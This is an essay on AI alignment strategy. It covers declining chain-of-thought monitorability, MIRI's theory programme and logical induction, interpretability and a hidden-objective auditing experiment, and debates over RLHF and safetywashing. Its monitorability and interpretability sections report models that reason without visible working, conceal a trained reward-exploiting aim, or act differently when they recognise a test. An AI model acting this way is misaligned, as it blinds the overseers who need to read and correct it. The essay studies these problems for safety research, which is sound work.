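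Before these experiments, a company that found a bad batch of coding data in its training set could reasonably have fixed the coding problem and retested only the model's coding. Now it has a reason to retest the whole model after any narrow training, including training by its customers, and a regulator has a reason to require this. Such retesting makes sense under all of the plans, but people probably wouldn't have discovered the need for it by thinking about plans.

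The effect on estimates of how hard alignment is remains less clear. If a small mistake in training can spoil a model's general behaviour, alignment is harder than it looked. But researchers can partly predict the damage and find traces of narrow training inside a model, and some are testing forms of training that avoid the broad effect. The experiments also used deliberately bad data, so they can't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

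### Relying on visible reasoning

Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble. It contributes to what the *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Whether to rely on the chain of thought is a strategic decision about a technical property that researchers have now measured several times.

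In July 2025, a large group from across the field published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called visible reasoning a new opportunity for safety and recommended investing in monitoring it alongside other methods, but warned that such monitoring was imperfect and might not last. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could move the reasoning away from ordinary human language. Rewarding the reasoning for looking good could make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. Even rewarding only the final answer could have a similar effect, because much of the same network produces both. They therefore asked developers to consider how their development decisions would affect monitorability.

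The first measurements were encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can work far better than watching only its actions and final answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper on such tests, found that the best models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI tested how well models could control what they wrote in their reasoning when told to. They were bad at it, which the company called reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Someone planning a safety strategy that spring had good reason to count on visible reasoning for a while.

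By September the evidence was worse. OpenAI's system card for its new model Astra, quoted in the online post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reported that the model's reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The post argued that OpenAI had no promising replacement ready, though it was investing in other methods, and that visible reasoning would very probably be inadequate for its current purpose within a year. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change.

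In November, a group led by Jeffrey Wang at OpenAI studied what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Their paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), uses two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. The first ability increased with some changes in network design and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. The second could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models had written. Wang and colleagues called both measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

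The connection with perplexity matters most for strategy because a company can't easily avoid making its models better at predicting text, which is the purpose of their initial training. By contrast, it can avoid an unusual network design if it knows that the design makes its models harder to oversee. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the connection and asked every leading company to publish its own figures.

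In December, the AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems were, but the increase is nearly sevenfold. Recent models were also better at controlling what they wrote when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long reasoning. The institute had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

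Experts had predicted the direction of change correctly. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 interviews with people in companies, government, non-profits and universities, and predicted that oversight would erode unless somebody intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the properties were weakening "faster than we anticipated". The speed matters most to a planner here, because a safeguard that will last five years can protect a company throughout Plan C, while one that will last a year may fail before the company has handed over its safety research to AI systems.

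The decline in monitorability may not be inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training objective that made models' reasoning more useful to monitors, including in models whose monitorability had already declined. The paper distinguishes three problems: text that omits the relevant information, text that contains it in a form nobody can follow, and clear text that the monitor misjudges. The first is the most serious because no monitor, however good, can extract information that the text doesn't contain. It is still unclear whether the improvement would survive further training or hold up as models get better at solving problems without writing anything down.

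A strategist can now compare three options: paying for training that preserves visible reasoning, putting more money into methods that don't depend on it, and seeking an agreement to avoid designs that weaken it. Nobody could have compared them properly in July 2025, when there was a list of things that might weaken visible reasoning but little measurement of their effects. Technical researchers have since made those measurements without waiting for a settled strategy.

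### What experiments can and can't settle

Vanessa Kosoy, the theorist who disagreed with Yudkowsky about which target to aim for, contrasts two ways of reaching a solution. In the conservative approach, which Kosoy favours, people first stop as much AI development as they can. They then develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents until it supports alignment methods that deserve high confidence. They run experiments only after that, and design them to do little harm if the theory is wrong. They return to the theory if a test fails and move on to a slightly more ambitious test if it succeeds.

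In the incremental approach, which Kosoy attributes to the more safety-conscious people at the leading companies, developers first find a way to make AI more capable. They then look for a way to align the new system, check it with tests and interpretability tools, and try again if the check fails. Once the system passes, they repeat the process with a more capable one. The eventual goal of both approaches is to use an aligned system to defend the world against dangerous ones.

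Incrementalists therefore want experiments to show whether a method works well enough to continue, while Kosoy wants them to check a theory that already explains why the method should work. Without a theory, a good result could come from a system that is aligned, one that is pretending to be, or one whose reasoning is nothing like what its developers imagine. Researchers might be able to distinguish these cases with interpretability tools, but they would need a reason to trust the tools, and Kosoy thinks that reason has to come from a theory or from another reliable way of measuring the same thing. Kosoy argues that, in practice, companies count a system as aligned if it behaves well enough to sell.

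Kosoy also expects AI progress to be uneven. A new design could make old alignment methods useless and leave developers stuck for a long time, while details of the design leak to less careful rivals. Visible reasoning is a mild example. OpenAI's encouraging result of March 2026 was probably correct for the models it tested, but within nine months it was a poor guide to newer ones. Anyone who expects results from today's systems to apply to much stronger ones has to explain why those results will hold up longer than OpenAI's did.

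But the conservative approach has no quick way to replace these measurements. Kosoy admits that the theory is a long way from finished, and some critics doubt that such a theory is possible. The approach also depends on other people stopping, or at least slowing down, and they haven't stopped. Nobody could have used an existing theory of agents to find out how quickly models were learning to solve problems without written working. The incremental experiments have been much more useful for choosing what to do in the next two years, but Kosoy's complaint about them is hard to answer when the question is whether it will ever be safe to build a superintelligence.

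Christiano gives a different reason to distrust learning by trial and error. People usually solve technical problems by fixing failures as they happen, and settle arguments about method by seeing what works. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so reality "won't 'force us'" to solve it until it is too late. An aircraft maker loses customers when its planes crash, whereas a model with a hidden aim may stay useful and profitable until it becomes dangerous.

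Recent events support Christiano only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training after misalignment incidents, so visible failures can force a response. But these cases give no assurance about failures that nobody sees. Researchers therefore have reason to look for problems that don't yet cost anyone money, as Betley's group and the AI Security Institute did.

Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can fairly easily score a model on mathematics problems that it solves without showing its work, but the main question is whether the model would ever use that ability to pursue an aim of its own, which is much harder to find out. A field that judged itself by such scores could seem to make rapid progress without getting any closer to answering that question. Steinhardt's rule could worsen this bias toward what is easy to measure if researchers count the hours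 carefully but guess generously at how much they will learn.

Even good experiments may not bring alignment researchers to agree, because they often disagree only about systems that don't exist yet. The possible views range from thinking that anyone who can align a system below human level can align one above it to thinking that success below that level is no evidence of success above it.

Suppose two researchers both start out 50% confident that alignment is easy. If it is easy, both expect a current model to pass a certain test 90% of the time. If it is hard, the optimist expects the model to pass only 30% of the time, while the pessimist still expects it to pass 85% of the time. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, the optimist should now think there is a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% chance that alignment is easy, and the pessimist a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.85) = 51% chance. After five independent passes,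 the optimist should be more than 99% sure and the pessimist only 57%. They now disagree even though they started with the same confidence, saw the same evidence and reasoned correctly. Further passes would bring them together only slowly, and after twenty the pessimist would still be only about 76% sure.

If the model instead fails the first test, the optimist's 50% falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%, and the pessimist's to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.15) = 40%. Both move towards thinking that alignment is hard, but the optimist moves further, because the optimist thinks a failure is seven times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy, while the pessimist thinks it is only one and a half times as likely. Many of the people building the systems are optimists, and with these numbers, research that looks for failures changes optimists' minds more than research that collects successes changes pessimists'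 minds.

The two researchers in this example disagree about the 30% and the 85%, and running the test again won't resolve that. They would have to discuss why a model might pass even if alignment is hard, and then design a test that both think it would fail in that case. Some people in the field have proposed a more systematic version of this, in which researchers write down the assumptions that connect their work to an aligned AGI and others try to find flaws in them. The aim would be to agree on whether a line of research would help if it succeeded, which is a more modest goal than agreeing on which line is best. This is strategic work, but it requires understanding the technical research well enough to challenge it.

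## Two research programmes that began without an agreed route

Researchers at MIRI wrote down assumptions of this kind in 2014, when they had few results to defend. The first interpretability researchers looked inside neural networks largely because they wanted to know what was there, and a list of possible uses came years later. Neither group had an agreed plan that its results would fit into. Both programmes have now run long enough to serve as tests of what such work can produce.

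### MIRI's case for starting with theory

In 2014 nobody could experiment on an AI system with near-human ability, and nobody knew which methods would produce one. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) therefore chose problems they expected to matter whatever the methods turned out to be. They wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate when its programmers try to correct their mistakes.

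Soares and Fallenstein doubted that testing would be enough. In a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, a search program meant to design an oscillating circuit produced one that used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would not have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein thought a system cleverer than its designers would find far stranger shortcuts, so developers would also need a formal account of why it should behave well.

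One of their open problems is how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its off switch, but has no reason to press the switch itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it. Another concerns an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and betrays it, even though the copy is bound to make the same choice. A third problem is how an agent can trust a smarter successor. The agent can't work out everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter.

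MIRI (2015) explained that it found such problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Soares's diamond-making machine is an example. With unlimited computing power, a program could consider every hypothesis about where its observations come from, discard those that don't fit, and take the actions that the rest predict will earn the highest score. But the program can use each hypothesis only to predict observations. It can't identify and count the carbon atoms that a hypothesis describes, so it can't tell which future contains the most diamond. Even if it could, its idea of an atom might stop making sense once it discovered quantum mechanics.

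MIRI then kept the problems that people could work on immediately, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine. The last condition matters because people can't rely on an untrustworthy system to design a trustworthy one.

MIRI drew its theory of change from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but chess programs approximate it. MIRI hoped to find the equivalent of Shannon's tree for intelligent agents, so that later engineers would know what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate.

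By MIRI's count, forty-six years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. A theory of agents might take as long to become useful. Soares and Fallenstein also recognised that their work might prove irrelevant, but they called this a hazard of any work done in advance and thought it prudent to begin as soon as the problems looked approachable. In Ord's terms, they accepted nearsightedness in order to get the serial work done in time.

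### Logical induction

The programme's most celebrated result fills a gap in probability theory. Ordinary probability handles facts that a person hasn't observed, such as how a coin landed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that it can't handle facts that a person could work out but hasn't, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, a true statement is implied by every other statement, so if the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is. A perfect reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. An AI system that has to predict what a program will do before running it needs a less demanding standard.

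Garrabrant and colleagues found one by treating beliefs as prices in a market:

1. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.
2. The reasoner sets a price for each statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell at these prices. They must be reasonably fast, in the sense that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
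4. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 6 cents for later and later digits. As far as anyone can tell, about a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who buys these shares gains an average of 4 cents on each. That comes to $40 after 1,000 purchases and grows without limit. The trader can keep its risk small by never holding more than one unsettled share. If the price stays at 14 cents, another trader can profit by selling. In the long run the price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits. In that case, a trader who uses the method will make money until the prices reflect it.

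Traders can also profit without knowing whether a statement is true. Suppose a program prints a single number, and the reasoner prices "it prints 0" at 60 cents and "it prints 1" at 70 cents. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.30 and pays out at most $1. A logical inductor must learn to avoid patterns of such mistakes, often long before anyone has run the programs.

The paper proves that a computer can carry out a procedure with this property. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), lists twelve things that people had wanted from such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the procedure to meet only two of them, that a computer can run it and that no practical bettor can exploit it, and the other ten follow. For example, events given a probability of 30% should happen about 30%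 of the time, and the reasoner should expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

This is a real advance on a problem the 2014 agenda had listed as open, but it is much less clear that the result makes any AI system safer. The guarantees describe what happens eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. The procedure is also extremely slow and doesn't select which questions to work on next. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and hoped that designers could one day relate practical shortcuts to it. For that to happen, somebody would have to find a fast approximation, show that it keeps enough of the good properties, and persuade developers to use it.

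### What outsiders made of the work

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations and without knowing whether such research would ever apply to real systems. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the funder's technical advisers agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, explained its doubts more fully in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). He could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system.

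Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had little other alignment research to rely on. He lowered the figure to about 10% because he expected other research to go well, particularly work on training systems to reason in ways that people approve of. Soares replied that small early choices can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose how to mark the end of a piece of text, and that choice was still a major source of security flaws more than forty years later.

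Dewey nevertheless wanted to fund some of the work, partly because few others would. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence on whether its approach could apply to advanced AI. A small example shows why this can make sense at 10%. Suppose a research programme costs 20 units and has a 10% chance of being worth 100. Paying for all of it at once has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10. If the first 3 units would reveal whether the programme will succeed, a funder can pay those and continue only if it will, which raises the expected value to 0.1 × 80 − 0.9 × 3 = 5.3. The advantage depends on the early work being informative and on the funder being willing to stop.

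Logical induction supplied some of that information, although the theorem hadn't made any AI system safer. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years and attributed the increase largely to an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of the result. The funder was still sceptical because of the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

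### From new foundations to public warning

In 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on advanced machine learning systems, which was to take about half of its research time. In 2017 it began another programme, mostly unpublished, that soon became its largest. Soares said in 2018 that this programme used software and experiments to tackle the same confusions. He hoped to find a practical basis for building AI that people could align, one that didn't rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train neural networks.

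MIRI reported in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this newer programme had "largely failed". The statement was not a verdict on the 2014 agenda. MIRI was still publishing mathematical work on agents that year, including Kosoy's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. But the leadership had put its main hopes in the newer programme.

Soares didn't know whether that programme had failed because his team carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the theory was wrong. The team stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly. Soares wrote that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that research too slow to meet it is worth giving up even if it is sound. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI remained just as pessimistic about the alternatives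 other groups were pursuing.

In January 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence. A commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) summed up the reasoning by saying that if people can't speed up alignment work, they have to slow down capabilities. The commenter also wondered whether staff recruited for technical skill and optimism about alignment would be suited to the new task.

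MIRI's research thus eventually informed its strategy, as defenders of direct work would predict. But the research's failure is weak evidence that alignment is unachievable, because the team was small, it deliberately avoided the method behind today's leading systems, and its leaders couldn't tell which part had gone wrong.

Some of the programme's most useful effects were not mathematical. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail when few others were paying attention to it. Dewey noted that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, had made the problem a central theme of his work, and that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI were studying how to specify values and keep systems correctable. Academics took up these two subjects, both on the 2014 agenda, much more readily than logical uncertainty or the problem of trusting a smarter successor.

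### Wentworth's case for continuing

John Wentworth also wants theory to come first, but he thinks MIRI's questions were not quite right, because understanding agency in general was mostly a secondary aim of its work. In *The Plan*, published in late 2021, he proposes to clear up the basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this better than even odds of working in time, although his median date for AGI was only 10 to 15 years away.

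Wentworth objects that MIRI studied agents people might design, particularly ones that prove theorems about their successors. He wants a theory that also covers bacteria, cats, markets and trained neural networks. Such a theory should be easier to find, because there are many existing examples to check it against, and more likely to apply to whatever AI developers build. For instance, a theorist studying agents that copy themselves could add small errors to the copying and compare the results with evolution.

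He argues that without such a theory, trial and error has no reliable target, just as an engineer who keeps improving a glider's range will never reach the moon. His own research is on abstraction, or how a mind summarises a mass of detail as a "tree" or a "car". He hopes to build something like a thermometer for abstraction, which could be used to check, for example, whether a trained network has a concept of human values.

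This plan depends less on long timelines than MIRI's did. Wentworth planned to keep working on theory until AGI was 18 to 24 months away, then put together the best system that understanding at that point allowed. He expected partial progress to be useful too. If he had learned that AGI was two years away, he would have spent most of that time applying his work on abstraction to interpretability.

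He also predicted that the field would acquire a workable set of questions and tools within about five years, a period that is now roughly over. He left open whether anyone else would adopt them, and the field as a whole hasn't. *What just happened?* is a 2026 retrospective on alignment research by Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. Commenting on it, an early contributor to the mathematics of agents called the subject "an extremely fun field" with little connection to the AI that companies are now building. Ngo disagrees, and says in a follow-up that he is excited about the theory precisely as a way of aligning neural networks, though nobody has yet used it to align a leading model.

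### Interpretability

Interpretability research began with direct study of neural networks. In 2015 Chris Olah and colleagues at Google altered pictures to activate particular parts of an image-recognition network, which showed what those parts responded to. By 2020 Olah was at OpenAI, where his group traced how simple detectors combine into complicated ones. In one network, a detector for cars drew on others for windows, car bodies and wheels. Some of these researchers cared a great deal about safety, but curiosity motivated many of the questions, and there was no settled account of how the answers would prevent a catastrophe.

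The main obstacle was that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the original network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used this method on a tiny language model and broke down the activity of a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them easy to understand. A year later they found millions of features in one of the company's commercial models. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation.

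In 2022 Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, listed about twenty ways interpretability research might reduce the risk from AI. For example, researchers might catch a deceptive model before its release, predict what future systems would be like, or give regulators something to inspect. The length of the list is not entirely reassuring because, as Ngo points out, the future could go in so many ways that people can easily find a scenario in which their favourite research matters.

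Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, now head of CeSIA, reviewed these uses in 2023 and rejected nearly all of them. He thought other methods would achieve most of the same aims sooner, and that nobody was close to ruling out deception by looking inside a model. He also thought the subject attracted too many of the field's young researchers. His criticism was mostly about how well the tools would work in practice, so experiments could test it.

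Two sets of results published in March 2025 supported different conclusions. At Google DeepMind, Nanda's team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that weren't in the detectors' training data. A linear probe, a small classifier trained directly on a model's internal activity, did almost perfectly. Detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse. The team published the result and made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

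The other experiment was closer to the purpose that Segerie doubted most. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed faults in the systems that score AI answers. One supposed fault was that the systems gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. They then trained the model to exploit all but five of the faults. The model exploited those five as well, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores. Further training taught it not to admit to this aim.

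Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to elicit behaviour that would reveal it. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed to find the objective.

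This result is good evidence that auditors with full access can find a hidden aim, at least when someone has put one there. It is weaker evidence about interpretability, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the internal access. The invented documents described the faults openly, whereas in practice a model might acquire an aim that no document mentions. All the teams also investigated a model that had a hidden aim, so the experiment did not measure how often they would have reported one where none existed.

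Later in 2025 Nanda's team went further and adopted what it called a pragmatic approach, in which it would start from a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest method first, and judge success by measurable progress on that problem. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn shows what this can look like. Researchers found internal signs that the model had recognised a situation as a test. When they suppressed those signs, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This helps with a weakness Anthropic still listed in its 2026 *Risk Report*, that a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being observed.

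By early 2026, companies were using the simplest interpretability tools in their products. Google DeepMind was running probes in Gemini to spot misuse, after its researchers found that earlier designs failed on very long inputs. Anthropic had added probes to the filters that stop people from extracting dangerous information from its models. These uses are valuable, but they protect against harmful users more than against a model with harmful aims. They also rely on the kind of simple classifier that had outperformed the sparse autoencoders. Interpretability research has so far made more progress on the modest items in Nanda's list than on proving a model honest.

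### What two cases can show

Both programmes are famous, which makes them poor guides to how early research usually turns out. Suppose twenty programmes begin and two produce something useful. If people remember both successes and only two of the eighteen failures, half of the remembered programmes will have succeeded, although the true rate was 10%. People sometimes remember failures, such as MIRI's, but MIRI had well-known leaders and announced its disappointment, whereas many small projects from the same years simply stopped.

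Nobody knows what the same people would have done instead, either. Commenters on Ngo's retrospective argued over whether alignment research had done more good than harm, and one asked how anybody could assess a world in which nobody had publicly attempted it. The question is slightly easier for MIRI's mathematics, because hardly anyone else would have done it. But academics were also studying the insides of neural networks, so they would probably have found some of what Olah's groups found, perhaps a few years later. People also move between programmes. Evan Hubinger was at MIRI in 2020, comparing eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, and five years later he was one of the researchers behind Anthropic's auditing experiment, so it is hard to credit that experiment to only one programme.

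The programmes can also be compared by how much harm their failure would do. Ngo thinks it crucial that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was to understand agency, and a team that gets stuck at that step does little damage. Wei Dai, who developed one of the decision theories that MIRI studied, is more critical. He points out that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team, and he has heard from a former employee that it was later recruiting for a serious attempt. Ngo questions whether the plan still stood in 2016. MIRI never got as far as building such an AI, so the losses were money and several years of skilled people's time.

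The two negative results differ most in what other researchers could learn from them. Google DeepMind's team named the task, the method and the simpler method that beat it, so a researcher elsewhere could repeat the comparison or decide not to start a similar project. MIRI kept most of its 2017 programme private and couldn't say why it had failed. Other researchers could learn from its statement that a talented group had lost hope in an approach, but they got little help in avoiding the same mistakes or judging whether a better attempt might work.

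## How alignment work can increase the danger

MIRI's research used money and several years of skilled people's time. Critics of some other alignment research say its success increased the danger, because it made AI more capable and easier to sell, or fixed the faults that would have made companies hesitate before releasing a system. If they are right, the case for doing strategic analysis first is stronger, since analysis is most valuable when the work might do harm.

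Much of the argument has been about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that helped turn language models into chatbots.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so somebody has to specify what counts as a good result. That is easy for a video game with a score and hard for scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people judge the results instead. Their method repeats three steps:

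1. The system acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
2. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a score.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the system to earn the highest scores it can from the reward model, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

If the scores in the first clip add up to *R*₁ and those in the second to *R*₂, the reward model's predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

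e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

Equal totals give 50%, and totals of 2 and 1 give 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made, much as chess ratings are adjusted to fit game results.

Because the reward model replaces human judgment most of the time, people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. But when all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model for Pong sometimes captured only part of the goal. The system then learned to avoid losing points but not to try to score them, so the rallies went on endlessly.

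OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that had been trained to predict text from the internet rather than to do what users asked. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for the model to imitate, then rank several of the model's answers to the same request. They used the rankings to train a reward model, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

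The contractors preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. When the new model was the same size as GPT-3, they preferred its answers 85% of the time. On tasks where an answer should use only the information supplied, the new models' answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

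Ouyang and colleagues presented the low cost as good news for safety, because developers may not adopt an alignment method that is expensive or makes a model worse at other tasks. They also concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. Critics can use the same figures against alignment work, since a cheap method that improves a product more than making the model a hundred times larger is bound to have commercial effects. The new models also followed most harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

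### Whether RLHF hastened the chatbot boom

ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in late 2022. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that research in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Christiano wrote that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if somebody did. He expected much the same two failures as Shlegeris: people would be unable to judge an action's consequences, and a system would behave well only until it had real power. But researchers had to build a simple version of this training before they could study those failures or test remedies. One proposed remedy is to have AI systems debate each other to help a human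 judge, which uses the same technical parts as RLHF.

Christiano also thought the commercial effect was small. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have developed RLHF themselves once they needed it. He guessed that his own work in those years had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic in the comments found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and said RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the conversational format, the ease of access, and the public's earlier unawareness of how good language models already were mattered more than RLHF. He thought a chatbot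 trained only on examples of good dialogue would have caused much the same excitement.

Two pieces of evidence came up, and neither is conclusive. Christiano had seen only modest differences between two models OpenAI had released, one trained to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest and a later one trained with a reward model. But the two may also have been trained on different data. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which misbehaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic called it economically unviable. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, but Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

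Comparing estimates narrowed the disagreement between Christiano and the critic to a matter of weeks, though both were guessing. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano found this plausible and thought the increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole might bring it forward by one to four. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, and also worried about how many more companies would join the race.

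Whether early work on RLHF was worth the sixteen weeks depends on how much safety researchers gained from it. If it gave them an extra year to study RLHF's failures and develop better methods, it could be worthwhile even on the critic's figures. If no method that relies on human judgement can align a very capable system, they gained little. Christiano conceded that this, if true, would be a powerful argument against his work, but he didn't think it was true.

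Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that the early research made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that a harmful effect has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but it weakens his argument that the commercial harm was small because companies would have developed RLHF anyway. If a year's head start matters for alignment, it also matters when judging the harm of speeding up chatbots.

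Christiano also argued that holding such methods back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and make the change more abrupt when they found out. He compared holding them back to opposing a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn voters against new ones. The comparison is weaker if people would use the extra time to prepare, since a delay of several months could then be valuable.

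### Safety scores that rise with capability

Christiano warned against treating all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. Safety tests can cause a similar confusion. If more capable models automatically score higher on a test, a company can report that its new model is safer when it has only trained a bigger one. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such tests are.

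They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and found the combination of scores on which the models differed most. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this number with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety test, a higher score means a safer model.

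| What the test is used to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
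| Not repeating whatever answer the user favours | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

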